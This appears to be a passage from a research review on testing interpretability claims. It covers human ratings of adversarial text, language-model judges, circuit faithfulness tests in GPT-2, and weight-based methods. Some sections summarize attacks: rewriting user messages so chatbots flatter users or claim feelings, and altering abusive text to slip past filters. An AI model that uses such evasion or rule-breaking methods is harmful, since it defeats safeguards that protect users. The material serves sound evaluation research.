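The workers saw the original and altered texts together and rated the statement that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Morris and colleagues set 4 as the standard. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. In one review, TextFooler changed a "surprisingly romantic ride" to a "surprisingly sappy motorbike". The wording of the question matters because, as Morris and colleagues warn, people call two sentences "similar" if they share many words, even when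 the meanings differ.

In the suspicion test, workers read a shuffled mix of real and altered film reviews and judged which were which. They were right 69.2 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

The researchers then used the ratings to tighten TextFooler's limits. TextFooler represents words and sentences as vectors and measures their similarity by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way. Based on workers' ratings of word pairs, the researchers raised the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9. They tried five limits on the similarity of whole sentences and chose 0.98, where workers on average agreed that the meaning was the same. They also added an automatic grammar checker.

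| Texts | Meaning rating before | Meaning rating after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Business reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Short film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

Workers also became worse at spotting the altered reviews, with an accuracy of 58.8 percent.

A weak search probably explains little of the drop in attack success. Under the new limits, Morris and colleagues also tried GeneticAttack's search on the short reviews. It queried the classifier about 4,400 times per text instead of 27, yet success rose only from 10.6 to 12.0 percent. But the limits only approximate the raters' judgments and probably exclude some substitutions that people would accept. If so, 12 percent underestimates how often attacks succeed with texts that preserve meaning.

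The stricter limits change the conclusion for some claims but not others. The claim that synonyms never change this classifier's verdict is false under both the old limits and the stricter ones. The claim that synonyms can change the verdict on at most a fifth of short reviews is false under the old limits, but the searches under the stricter ones did not refute it.

### Nine attacks and 378 readers

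Morris and colleagues measured suspicion for only one of the two programs, on a single dataset. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) reports a much larger study, again with older sentiment classifiers. The researchers showed 378 adults texts of at most 50 words from nine word-substitution programs. In the first part, each person read five altered and five original texts, one at a time.

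| Readers' answers | Altered texts | Original texts |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment matches the dataset's label | 71.9% | 88.8% |
| "Computer-altered" | 60.3% | 21.4% |
| Clarity of meaning, from 1 to 4 | 2.60 | 3.44 |

Readers suspected about a fifth of the original texts, so some suspicion should be expected even when a text is natural. They knew from the questionnaire that some texts had been altered, which probably made them more suspicious than in ordinary reading.

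The programs ranked differently on different questions. Readers suspected 50.6 percent of the texts from a program called BAE, fewer than average, but recognized the intended sentiment in only 55.4 percent, little better than guessing. TextFooler's texts kept their sentiment 85.9 percent of the time, yet readers suspected 61.5 percent of them. A researcher who screened only for suspicion would favor BAE's texts, even though many no longer convey the intended sentiment.

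Readers were much more likely to suspect that a computer had altered a text when the writing was unclear. They labeled 86.8 percent of the least clear altered texts as computer-altered, but only 25.5 percent of the clearest.

The findings on grammar are harder to trust. Dyrmishi and colleagues report that readers suspected 44.6 percent of the texts in which they saw grammar errors and 73.0 percent of those in which they saw none. But the questionnaire asked whether a text *respected* the rules of grammar, so "yes" meant that it had no errors. If the analysis counted "yes" as reporting an error, the two figures are swapped, and readers were more suspicious of texts in which they saw errors. This would also explain why BERTAttack had the fewest reported errors of the nine programs when readers saw its texts alone but the most added errors when they saw the originals alongside, and why CLARE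 had the reverse pattern.

The question about added errors doesn't have this problem, because a "yes" clearly meant an error. Readers said the programs had added errors to 40.6 percent of the texts, while LanguageTool, the grammar checker that Morris and colleagues also used, found errors in only 17.7 percent. Some of the gap may come from readers reporting awkward wording as bad grammar. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) makes the related point that grammaticality is a category from linguistic theory, whereas speakers can directly observe only how natural a sentence sounds.

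### Prompts for current models

Language models can now write the altered texts, and the results look far more natural. In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had language models rewrite real messages to ChatGPT to make a chatbot more likely to break certain rules, for example by flattering the user or claiming to have feelings. They kept a rewrite only if a chatbot broke the rule in response and Claude Opus 4.6 did not rank the rewrite last when comparing it with three other messages by how likely a person was to have written each one.

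Seven people then saw ten pairs, each with a real message and a rewrite, and tried to pick the real one. They were right in 20 of 70 choices (29 percent), so they mostly took the rewrite for the real message. Raters who couldn't tell the two apart would have been right about half the time, yet the researchers conclude that the rewrites are indistinguishable from real messages.

One possible reason is that people expect human writing to be more polished than it is. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), readers found the AI-written text easier to read in about 70 percent of pairs, but tended to assume the more readable text was human-written. If raters of prompts make the same assumption, they will reject some of the messy text that users type. A mechanism claim could then go unrefuted because the raters had excluded real user messages from the inputs it covers.

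Newer models also break the rules when tested on the real and rewritten messages in *EUDAIMONIA*. Of 26 models, Grok-4.7 did so least often, in 13.8 percent of checks. The contrast with the low success rates under Morris and colleagues' strict limits is partly due to the task, since a rewrite in *EUDAIMONIA* had to stay close to its source in topic and tone but could change the user's request.

There is less evidence on token-by-token searches. In *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (2025), people compared optimized product descriptions from two methods without knowing which method produced each, and found the newer method's descriptions more fluent and less artificial. The comparison doesn't show whether readers would accept either method's descriptions as human writing.

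Longer texts may also hide changes better. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) reports that annotators with experience in academic writing found synonym substitutions in research papers hard to detect, even when told about the tampering. Dyrmishi and colleagues' readers examined texts of at most 50 words, so each altered word stood out more.

### Language models as judges

A search can produce thousands of candidates, too many for people to read, so researchers increasingly use a language model to judge them. On ordinary text, these judges agree fairly well with people about fluency. In *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026), a judge's fluency scores for 100 model outputs correlated at 0.86 with human scores. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) also reports sufficient agreement on fluency, based on 1,200 texts that its authors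 scored without knowing their source.

Adversarial texts are a harder case, and the judge can be too strict or too lenient. The naturalness filter in *EUDAIMONIA* rejected many texts that human raters would have accepted, since raters identified the real message in only 36 percent of pairs even when the filter had rejected the rewrite. The judge of preserved meaning in *SECA* (2025) accepted every rewording that the two human annotators accepted, but one annotator rejected 23 percent of the rewordings the judge accepted, and the other rejected 32 percent.

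A judge's skill at grammar can cause errors. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) concerns benchmarks of sentence pairs in which one sentence is supposed to be acceptable and the other unacceptable. A check of such a benchmark is supposed to find the pairs where people disagree with the intended labels. The paper notes that a model that follows those labels more faithfully than people do will not report these pairs.

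The instructions also determine how strict a judge is. *SilentStriker* (2025) told its judge to be as generous as possible and let it give 60 to 80 points out of 100 to meaningless text that contained recognizable words. Repeating the judgment doesn't solve this because, as *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) points out, a judge can agree closely with itself and still agree little with people.

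Searches can also exploit a judge's mistakes, as they do with perplexity. In *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022) showed this with GPT-2 and other models of its generation. They changed words in real sentences while keeping each sentence at least as probable according to a chosen model. When they asked 100 native English speakers which sentence in a pair they were more likely to encounter, the speakers systematically chose the originals. In another comparison, GPT-2 rated "Anybody can behead a rattles an an antelope" as far more probable than "You can reach his stories on an instant", but all ten people who saw the pair chose the second sentence.

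A model judge's average agreement with people on ordinary text is therefore weak evidence that it will be right about the few texts a search returns. A model can discard obvious gibberish, but people should check any counterexample that a refutation depends on, along with a sample of the rejected texts.

### Attackers who don't need to look natural

In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) reject the demand for natural-looking text in security research. Someone who wants to get an abusive message past a filter needs the filter to let it through and readers to understand it, but it doesn't matter if those readers notice that the text looks odd. Chen and colleagues therefore prioritize preserving meaning and making few queries over fluency and small changes.

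Chen and colleagues' human ratings support this. Annotators scored how well altered texts still conveyed the harmful meaning in two kinds of task, on a scale up to 2. Texts from BERTAttack averaged 0.45 and 0.35, while crude edits modeled on what real users do averaged 1.78 and 1.98. The researchers concede, however, that spam and fake news work better when they read naturally.

This argument doesn't apply to claims about ordinary use. A claim that a latent detects complaints in customers' messages covers what customers write when they complain, so text that someone has disguised to get past a filter is outside its scope. Chen and colleagues themselves limit their argument to the use of adversarial texts in security, and say that well-made synonym substitutions remain useful for explaining models.

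But if a company uses that latent to block abusive messages, the claim it relies on covers attackers, so looking suspicious is no reason to discard a counterexample. Since attackers are people, a claim about "inputs people would write" includes their texts unless it names a setting that excludes them.

### Majority and unanimity

Raters often disagree. When ten workers rated whether a text's meaning had survived, an average of only about five chose the most common of Morris and colleagues' five options. Researchers usually report agreement as κ, which corrects for chance:

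$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. κ can be misleading when nearly all verdicts are the same. In *The Silent Saboteur* (2025), three annotators judged the naturalness of three attack methods on the same 17 factual questions. The published percentages imply an observed agreement of about 92 percent for each method, which is what would result if the annotators had split on two of the 17 cases each time. Yet κ was 0.56 for the method they rated most natural, and 0.80 and 0.82 for the others. κ was lower for the first method because 90 percent of its verdicts were "natural", which made chance agreement high, and not because the annotators disagreed more about natural-looking cases.

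Researchers also need a rule for turning split verdicts into a decision. Suppose someone claims that a neuron's activation stays below 1 on every message a bank customer might write without mentioning a month. A search finds "Kindly do the needful before the rent falls due", which raises the activation to 4. Seven of ten raters think a customer could have written it. The other three reject it because they don't know the phrase "do the needful", which is common in Indian English.

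A majority rule places the message within the scope of the claim, so the message refutes it, while a unanimity rule excludes the message and leaves the claim unrefuted, even though the neuron did the same thing in both cases. The majority rule works better here because the three objections reflect what those raters have read, not what customers write.

Morris and colleagues' data give a rough idea of how strict such rules are. Their raters called real film reviews computer-altered in 186 of 1,000 judgments and reviews altered by TextFooler in 570 of 1,000. If each rater decides independently with these probabilities, the rules would admit the following shares of reviews.

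| Rule for ten raters | Real reviews admitted | Altered reviews admitted |
|---|---|---|
| At least six accept | 98% | 22% |
| At least seven accept | 90% | 8% |
| All ten accept | 13% | 0.02% |

Raters probably tend to object to the same texts, so unanimity would admit more than 13 percent of real reviews, but it would still exclude much ordinary writing. Unanimity also becomes stricter as the panel grows. By the same calculation, a panel of three would unanimously accept 54 percent of real reviews. Researchers can avoid choosing a rule arbitrarily by having the panel rate real texts first, then picking a rule that admits, say, 90 percent of them.

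Another weakness of majority rules is that a search that submits many candidates can get some through by chance. With 50 altered reviews and a threshold of seven, about four would pass this way. A second panel that hasn't seen the first verdicts should therefore rate any counterexample that passes.

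## Searching only within a task template: three published circuits

Researchers don't need raters to decide whether an input is in scope if every input comes from the template used for the original claim. Many circuit claims rest on such templates, which are fixed sentences with slots for names, objects or years. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso tested three of these circuits by filling the slots at random, without an optimizer, and looking for the sentences on which the circuit and the full model disagreed most.

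### The three tasks

In indirect object identification (IOI), the model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced this ability in GPT-2 small to 26 attention heads. In this account, some heads detect which name occurs twice, others keep the model from attending to that name, and a third group copies the remaining name to the output. The item given and the place play no part in the proposed mechanism. On average, the circuit kept 87 percent of the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one.

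In the docstring task, a small four-layer model reads the first line of a Python function and part of its docstring, which describes the function's parameters one by one. If the function has the parameters "order, match, fields, model, old, parent" and the docstring has just described "fields" and "model", the next word should be "old".

The greater-than task uses sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should complete with a number above 32. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) found that a few attention heads in GPT-2 small pass on the start year, and that the multilayer perceptrons in the last four layers make later years more likely. On average, this circuit recovered 89.5 percent of the model's performance.

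### Resample ablation and KL divergence

Circuit tests differ in which activations replace those outside the circuit. Resample ablation takes them from a second text, the corrupted input, which follows the same template but lacks the information that determines the answer. For IOI, the corrupted input has three different names, as in "Then, Samuel and Adam went to the garden. Daniel gave a drink to".

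As in activation patching, the program runs the model on the clean input and inserts stored activations from the corrupted input, but only on connections outside the circuit. The same attention head can therefore send clean information to one component and corrupted information to another.

If the circuit includes everything that matters, the model's prediction should hardly change. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso measured the change by the KL divergence over the whole vocabulary:

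$$D_{KL}\big(M(x)\,\|\,C(x,\tilde{x})\big) = \sum_v M(v \mid x)\,\ln\frac{M(v \mid x)}{C(v \mid x,\tilde{x})}$$

M is the probability the full model assigns to token v after the clean input x. C is the probability the circuit assigns to v when the corrupted input x̃ supplies everything else. If the model is almost certain of one token, a divergence of 5 means the circuit gives that token a probability of about 1 in 150, and a divergence of 14 means about 1 in a million.

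### The worst of a million pairs

For each task, the researchers drew 1,000 clean and 1,000 corrupted inputs and tested all million combinations.

| Task | Mean divergence | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 5.31 |

The worst IOI sentence was "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The model's top prediction was "Tiffany", and the circuit's was "them", which would suit the corrupted sentence about Samuel, Adam and Daniel. Six of the ten worst pairs involved a kiss or a necklace, and the other four involved a basketball. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that some components outside the circuit are inactive in most sentences but become active when the object is romantic. When they grouped all the pairs by object, the circuit again did especially badly at the extremes for kisses and necklaces,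 but it also did so for some other combinations of object and place. Romance is at most part of the explanation, since it doesn't account for the basketball pairs. The dataset also has only eight objects, which makes it hard to separate romance from other properties of the words.

In the docstring task, seven of the ten worst pairs shared one corrupted input, a function with the parameters "key, file, filename, files, line, expected". In all seven, the circuit's first choice was "file", which was not in the clean input and so must have come through components outside the circuit. But this was only one of a thousand corrupted inputs, and the researchers could not statistically confirm any general pattern in the docstring failures.

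The greater-than circuit did much better. Its top prediction matched the model's in all ten of its worst pairs. These pairs combined a late start year, such as 1694, with a corrupted year ending in 01. Only five end years are possible after 94, compared with 98 after 01, so any influence from the corrupted input spreads probability over many wrong years. If the model gave all permitted years equal probability, replacing its prediction for 94 with its prediction for 01 would produce a divergence of ln(98/5), or about 3.0. This explains which pairs do worst, but not the full divergence of 5.31.

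The exact sizes of the largest divergences are doubtful. In two of the ten worst IOI pairs, the circuit's top-ranked token was still the right name, although the listed divergence was above 13. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so the top-ranked token always has a probability of at least 1 in 50,000, which is hard to reconcile with a divergence that large.

### Whether free pairing widened the claim

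The test reused the datasets from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) but paired the inputs more freely. In the original IOI pairs, the clean and corrupted sentences have the same object and place and differ only in the names. In the original greater-than pairs, the event and the century stay the same.

A circuit claim therefore has two ranges, the set S of clean inputs and the set R(x) of corrupted inputs allowed for each of them:

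$$\text{for every } x \in S \text{ and every } \tilde{x} \in R(x):\quad D_{KL}\big(M(x)\,\|\,C(x,\tilde{x})\big) \le \varepsilon$$

Free pairing leaves S unchanged but enlarges R(x), which makes the claim stronger, as widening S does. Components outside the circuit can still carry the information that the object is a necklace under the original pairing, but under free pairing they may carry the information that it is a snack.

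In an appendix, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso repeated the test on a million pairs per task, matched as in the original datasets.

| Task, original pairing | Mean divergence | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

Most of the average divergence in the main test thus came from the free pairing. If each claim allows a divergence of up to 1 on every template sentence, the IOI and docstring claims fail under both the free and the original pairing, while the greater-than claim fails only under the free pairing.

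The IOI counterexamples also change. In the ten worst matched pairs printed in the paper, the circuit always repeated the giver's name. In one sentence, Stephen and Jacob have fun at the house, and Jacob then gives someone a necklace. The model chose "Stephen" and the circuit chose "Jacob". Chance overlap between names explains part of this. In three of the ten pairs, including this one, the corrupted sentence listed the wrongly chosen name first, where the clean sentence has the right answer. But six pairs had no name in common, and their divergences were still between 5.6 and 6.6. All ten sentences contain "had a lot of fun at the", so the wording of the template may matter as much as the object.

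Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend free pairing by arguing that the object and the place play no role in the published explanation of IOI. Wang and colleagues' experiments are ambiguous on this point. They replaced only the names when searching for the important heads, but when checking the finished circuit, they replaced the other heads' outputs with averages over sentences that had the same wording but various objects and places. Those averages contain no information about the particular object, so the circuit had already passed a test without that information, though only on average. The measure was also more lenient, because it compared only the scores of the two names, while the KL divergence also penalizes a shift from "Tiffany" to "them".

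Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, argue that a circuit can't be evaluated separately from the ablation, because the ablation partly defines the task. Resample ablation removes only information that differs between the two inputs. In a toy model built from a known program, the only information the model uses from one connection is the positions of the tokens. These are the same for every input, so a circuit can omit the connection under resample ablation, but it needs the connection if the researcher sets the omitted activations to zero instead. A circuit claim that doesn't specify R(x) is therefore incomplete.

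Miller and colleagues found that, even by the original measure, the IOI circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences. The share of the model's preference that the circuit recovered varied widely, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Some of these probably come from dividing by a preference close to zero. The wide spread among ordinary sentences is harder to dismiss, so the case against the IOI circuit doesn't depend on KL divergence.

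A stricter test can also reject a circuit that diverges very little from the full model. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested whether the circuit and the full model were about equally likely to score higher on a random task input. All three circuits failed, including the greater-than circuit. A circuit that scores even slightly lower on every sentence fails this test, so the result is compatible with a maximum divergence of 0.60. Shi and colleagues also found that the IOI and greater-than circuits matched the model better than random circuits 90 percent as large as the whole model. These two circuits contain much, but not all, of what matters for the task.

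### Sentences the model gets wrong

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested whether circuits reproduce the model's own mistakes on template sentences. GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name in 884 of 100,000 IOI sentences. The researchers tested four kinds of circuit, including the original 26 heads, and replaced activations outside each circuit with averages. The circuits agreed with the model on 97.3 to 99.5 percent of the sentences it got right, but on only 11.4 to 41.7 percent of those it got wrong. The original 26 heads reproduced 15.2 percent of the errors. Because only two names were possible answers, a circuit that did not reproduce an error chose the correct name.

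The model's errors may simply be close calls that any small inaccuracy in the circuit would reverse. To test this, Zhang and colleagues compared the errors with correct answers on which the model was equally uncertain. Several gaps in other tasks narrowed under this comparison, but a gap remained for every IOI circuit.

They then searched for omitted heads that would restore the errors. Adding outputs from 63 combinations of head and token position raised the share of errors reproduced on new sentences from 14.2 to 75.1 percent, while agreement on correct answers fell by less than half a percentage point. Random additions with the same structure reproduced at most 41.3 percent of the errors.

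The extended circuit reproduced 137 errors that the original circuit did not. The researchers kept the sentence the same but replaced what the added heads passed on from the object's position with what they would have passed on if the object had been "snack". This corrected 107 of the 137 errors. So information about the object can affect which name the circuit chooses, contrary to the published explanation. The experiment doesn't show which property of the object matters, and the researchers' example is a bone rather than a kiss. But the result strengthens the case for free pairing, because holding the object fixed can hide a gap in the circuit.

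The size of the gap depends on the ablation. With resample ablation, the 26 heads reproduced 40.6 percent of the model's errors, but their agreement with it on correct answers fell to 91.2 percent. One automatically discovered docstring circuit showed no such gap, agreeing with the model on 69.4 percent of its errors and 65.6 percent of its correct answers. Zhang and colleagues left out the greater-than task because GPT-2's first choice on it is always correct.

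Defenders of a claim can't dismiss a counterexample drawn at random from the claim's own template as text the claim never covered, or as a quirk that ordinary inputs would never trigger. They could raise either objection to gibberish found by an optimizer. Even with template sentences, people can disagree about the ablation and about what counts as an error. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small answers 79.7 percent of IOI sentences correctly, while Wang and colleagues found that it preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3 percent of the time. The difference probably comes mostly from whether words such as "the" count as possible answers. If they do, there are many more errors for a circuit to explain.

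A natural error can also support a mechanism claim. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-2 passages with an extra sentence in the middle. In one, John and Mary go to the store, Mary has a good day, and John then gives someone a bottle of milk. The model has to name the recipient. It preferred the wrong name 23.4 percent of the time, compared with 0.4 percent when the middle sentence repeated John's name instead. A mechanism that avoids repeated names should have trouble when both names occur twice, so these errors are expected if the claim is true. An error refutes the claim only if the proposed mechanism would have produced a different answer.

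### Different circuits with the same function

After the failures on kisses and necklaces, a researcher might search for a new circuit using only romantic sentences. Even if the new circuit had different connections, that would not be enough to show that GPT-2 has a separate mechanism for romance. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) show why in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a simple copying task, in which a sequence such as "A B C D" appears, "A B C" appears again later, and the model has to predict "D". They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data.

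Circuits for rare tokens were larger than circuits for common ones and had different connections. But connections found only with one group of tokens also improved performance on the others. The connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance in all but the smallest model. Repeated searches with the same kind of tokens returned different circuits, so some of the variation came from the search itself. Makou and colleagues also tested their method on small models trained to use two different rules, and it detected the separate mechanisms.

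Evidence for a romance mechanism would therefore have to be functional, such as showing that restoring some omitted heads improves the circuit's predictions much more on prompts about kisses and necklaces than on those about drinks and computers.

### What random sampling can miss

The binomial calculation behind uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's percentile bounds also gives the number of samples needed:

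$$\Pr(\hat{x}_p \ge x_p) = F\big(\lceil (p+m)\,n \rceil - 1;\ n,\ p\big)$$

Here x_p is the true p-th percentile of the divergence, and x̂_p is the value at rank ⌈(p+m)n⌉ when the n sampled divergences are sorted from lowest to highest. The margin m makes the estimate conservative, and F is the cumulative binomial distribution. To find the sample size, a researcher increases n until the probability reaches the desired confidence.

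For the 95th percentile with a margin of 0.04, 59 samples give 95 percent confidence. The rank is then 59, so the estimate is the largest divergence in the sample. This estimate falls below the true 95th percentile only if all 59 samples do, which has probability 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5 percent. A simpler formula based on Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on sampling error, requires 937 samples.

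The formula assumes independent samples. In the main test, the million pairs reused the same 1,000 clean and 1,000 corrupted inputs, so the researchers count them as only 1,000 samples. The formula then gives about 93 percent confidence for an estimate of the 99th percentile with a margin of 0.005. In the test with the original pairing, they drew a million pairs independently, so the formula applies directly.

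A percentile bound doesn't limit the worst case. If one in 10,000 template sentences causes a failure, a sample of 1,000 clean sentences has a 90 percent chance of including no sentence that causes one, even if each is paired with a thousand corrupted ones.

A researcher can test every input from a small template. Hanna and colleagues' greater-than dataset has 120 nouns and 768 start years, which makes about 92,000 sentences. Under the original pairing, each sentence has only one corrupted partner. If uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso used lists of similar length, their million matched pairs probably covered nearly the whole template, and their maximum of 0.60 is close to the true maximum. An almost exhaustive search would then have failed to refute the greater-than claim.

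The IOI template allows far more combinations of names, but its list of objects has only eight entries, so no sample from the template, however large, can reveal a failure on a ninth object. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that the circuit would do even worse on untested inputs, and ask what would happen if Mary secretly planned to give someone an atomic bomb. To find out, a researcher would have to add objects to the list or let a search choose them, and the claim would then have to cover more than the original template.

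## Claims read from the weights, and narrowing a claim after a counterexample

A template, an edit budget or a perplexity limit always leaves some inputs untested. A claim about what a layer does would avoid this problem if it were derived from the weights alone, because a trained model's weights are the same for every input. The claim would hold for gibberish as well as for ordinary sentences, so nobody would have to decide which inputs are natural. Researchers can derive such claims for some small networks. For language models they usually also need data, mostly to decide which parts of the weights matter, and their claims are then only as general as that data.

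### A formula without exceptions

Most multilayer perceptrons apply a nonlinear function to every neuron, which makes it hard to calculate from the weights what a layer will do. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied a kind of layer that uses multiplication instead. A bilinear layer multiplies its input x by two weight matrices and then multiplies the two results entry by entry. Its output in any chosen direction, such as the score for the digit 3, is

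$$x^\top Q\,x = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(v_i \cdot x)^2$$

The matrix Q comes from the weights alone, and v_i and λ_i are its eigenvectors and eigenvalues. For each eigenvector, the layer computes how well the input matches that pattern, squares the result and multiplies it by λ_i. The formula is an identity, so no input can refute it.

It also has consequences that a search through real images would never test. Squaring removes the sign, so x and −x give the same output. If the network has no bias terms (constants added to its sums), an image and a copy with every pixel value negated must get the same scores, although no real image has negative pixel values.

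The full formula is too long to be an explanation, with up to 512 patterns per digit in the image models. Pearce and colleagues found that a handful of patterns per digit preserved almost all of the accuracy. But they measured accuracy on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, so the shortened claim again depends on data.

A bound on the error would avoid that. If a researcher sorts the patterns by the size of their eigenvalues and keeps the first k, the formula implies

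$$\text{error} \le |\lambda_{k+1}| \cdot \|x\|^2$$

Suppose the largest discarded eigenvalue is 0.05. The error is then at most 0.2 for an input vector of length 2, but could be 20 for one of length 20. The short claim should therefore be limited to inputs up to a certain length, and the weights determine how accurate it is for those inputs. Many language models rescale each vector to a roughly fixed length before it enters a layer, so one bound could cover every text in such a model. Pearce and colleagues suggest that bounds based on the leftover weights could support safety guarantees, though a bound on one layer is far from a bound on a whole model.

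In deeper models, researchers also need to know which output directions are worth explaining. For a six-layer model trained on short children's stories, Pearce and colleagues took these directions from sparse autoencoders, which depend on their training text. One latent activated on negations such as "not" and made positive words more likely to follow. Its two main eigenvectors predicted its activation fairly well, with a correlation of 0.66, but only over tokens on which the latent was active, so the result is weak evidence about when the latent stays inactive, even though the formula covers every input.

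### Images built to confirm a claim

Adversarial inputs can also confirm a mechanism claim. If the network uses an eigenvector's pattern to recognize 3s, adding the right pattern to other digits should make the network mistake them for 3s. Pearce and colleagues calculated such patterns, which they call masks, from the weights, without training anything or running the network.

Adding the eigenvector itself could fail because it overlaps with the eigenvectors of other digits. The researchers therefore took a set of leading eigenvectors and used the pseudoinverse, a standard matrix operation, to find a mask that matches one of them and none of the others. The eigenvector looked like a 3, but the mask did not. The mask still lowered accuracy much more than a copy with its pixels randomly shuffled, and the network often misread the masked digits as 3s. The researchers had trained this network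 on noisy images, which should have made it harder to fool.

In a second network, trained without noise, the eigenvectors emphasized a few pixels near the edge of the image, which suggested overfitting. Masks confined to edge pixels that are active in fewer than 1 percent of images also caused the predicted mistakes.

The evidence is stronger because a masked digit is a very unnatural input. If the eigenvectors looked like digits only because they resemble an average of the training images, there would be no reason to expect a pattern unlike a 3 to make the network classify an image as a 3. The shuffled masks rule out the simpler explanation that any disturbance of that strength would have the same effect. A naturalness constraint would have excluded these images and the evidence they provide. The masks can't establish how much the network relies on this eigenvector when it recognizes an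 ordinary 3.

### Splitting a language model into rank-one parts

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a weight-based method to a complete, if small, language model. It has four layers and 67 million parameters, and they trained it on part of the Pile. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, approximates each weight matrix by a sum of simple matrices:

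$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top$$

Each term is a rank-one matrix, called a part. It measures how far the incoming activation vector points along V_c, then adds that amount of U_c to the output. A matrix may have more parts than rows or columns. The researchers split 24 matrices into 38,912 parts, about 10,000 of which were in use. On average, 205 mattered at each token.

The parts and a small remainder add up exactly to the original weights, so their sum behaves like the model on every input. But this is true of any set of matrices with the same total, including a random set. The more informative claim, that only about 205 parts matter at a given token and the rest could be removed, depends on data.

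A second network uses the model's activations on a text to assign each part a causal importance g between 0, for a part the model can do without, and 1, for one it needs. Bushnaq and colleagues trained this network and the parts together on the Pile, so its estimates may be wrong on very different text. The labels for the parts also come from texts on which the parts were important. Even an analysis that the researchers describe as static, meaning independent of data, uses one statistic from real text. Reversing the signs of both U_c and V_c leaves a part unchanged, so they needed average activations to tell whether two parts typically raise or lower attention.

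To test the importance values, the method multiplies each part by a mask

$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c, \qquad 0 \le r_c \le 1$$

A part with importance 1 stays on, while r_c sets a part with importance 0 anywhere from off to on. Ideally, the model's output stays nearly the same for all values of r.

This is stricter than switching off all the unimportant parts together. Suppose one part adds 3 to a score and another subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the score by 3, so both count as important. Bushnaq and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which each training text gets its own part, designed to reproduce the model's output on that text and marked unimportant on all others. This lookup table works perfectly when all the other parts are off, but it fails the stricter test, where some of them may stay on and interfere.

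### An adversary that chooses ablations

There are far too many combinations of r values to try them all, so training uses some chosen at random and others chosen by an adversary, which adjusts the r values by gradient ascent to change the model's output as much as possible. When the researchers trained without the adversary and ran it afterwards, it could find combinations that made the output worse than random guessing.

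This adversary chooses which parts to ablate (weaken or remove), but not the texts, which come from the Pile. The condition covers every ablation but not every input, so it is not a universal claim. A separate test would search for a counterexample text, on which the second network marks a part as unimportant although the model needs it.

The table gives the results on 128 texts of 512 tokens. The last column is the KL divergence between the outputs of the original and the ablated model.

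| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

After 20 steps, a typical next token is about 2.3 times less probable than in the original model, so the decomposition is somewhat robust to a search of that length. It is not robust to 160 steps, after which the divergence exceeds 10.8, the most that guessing evenly among all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary could give. The ablated model is therefore confidently wrong. Even without an adversary, the approximation is noticeably imperfect. With random masks, the model predicted text only about as well as the original had after 27 percent of its training.

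Adversarial ablation can change the conclusion about a single ordinary sentence. In "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues found six parts that seemed to explain this. The probability was 0.895 with only those six on, and 0.969 when the others were on at random strengths. When the adversary chose the strengths of the others, the probability fell below 0.0005. A search for a set of parts that withstands the adversary returned 150 parts. The six parts are enough to produce "her" on their own, but not to suppress everything else the model might predict.

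A test on another prompt suggests that adversarial masking, the strict method, is more accurate here, although one could reasonably object that the adversary creates a state the model never enters by itself. The prompt was "< u , v", which the model completes with ">". Removing the outputs of the first of the two middle attention layers from the full model reduced the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.015, so the model needs them. With ordinary masking, removing them left the probability at almost 1, which would have led the researchers to conclude that the layer was irrelevant. With adversarial masking, the probability fell to 0.021.

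### How much robustness is enough

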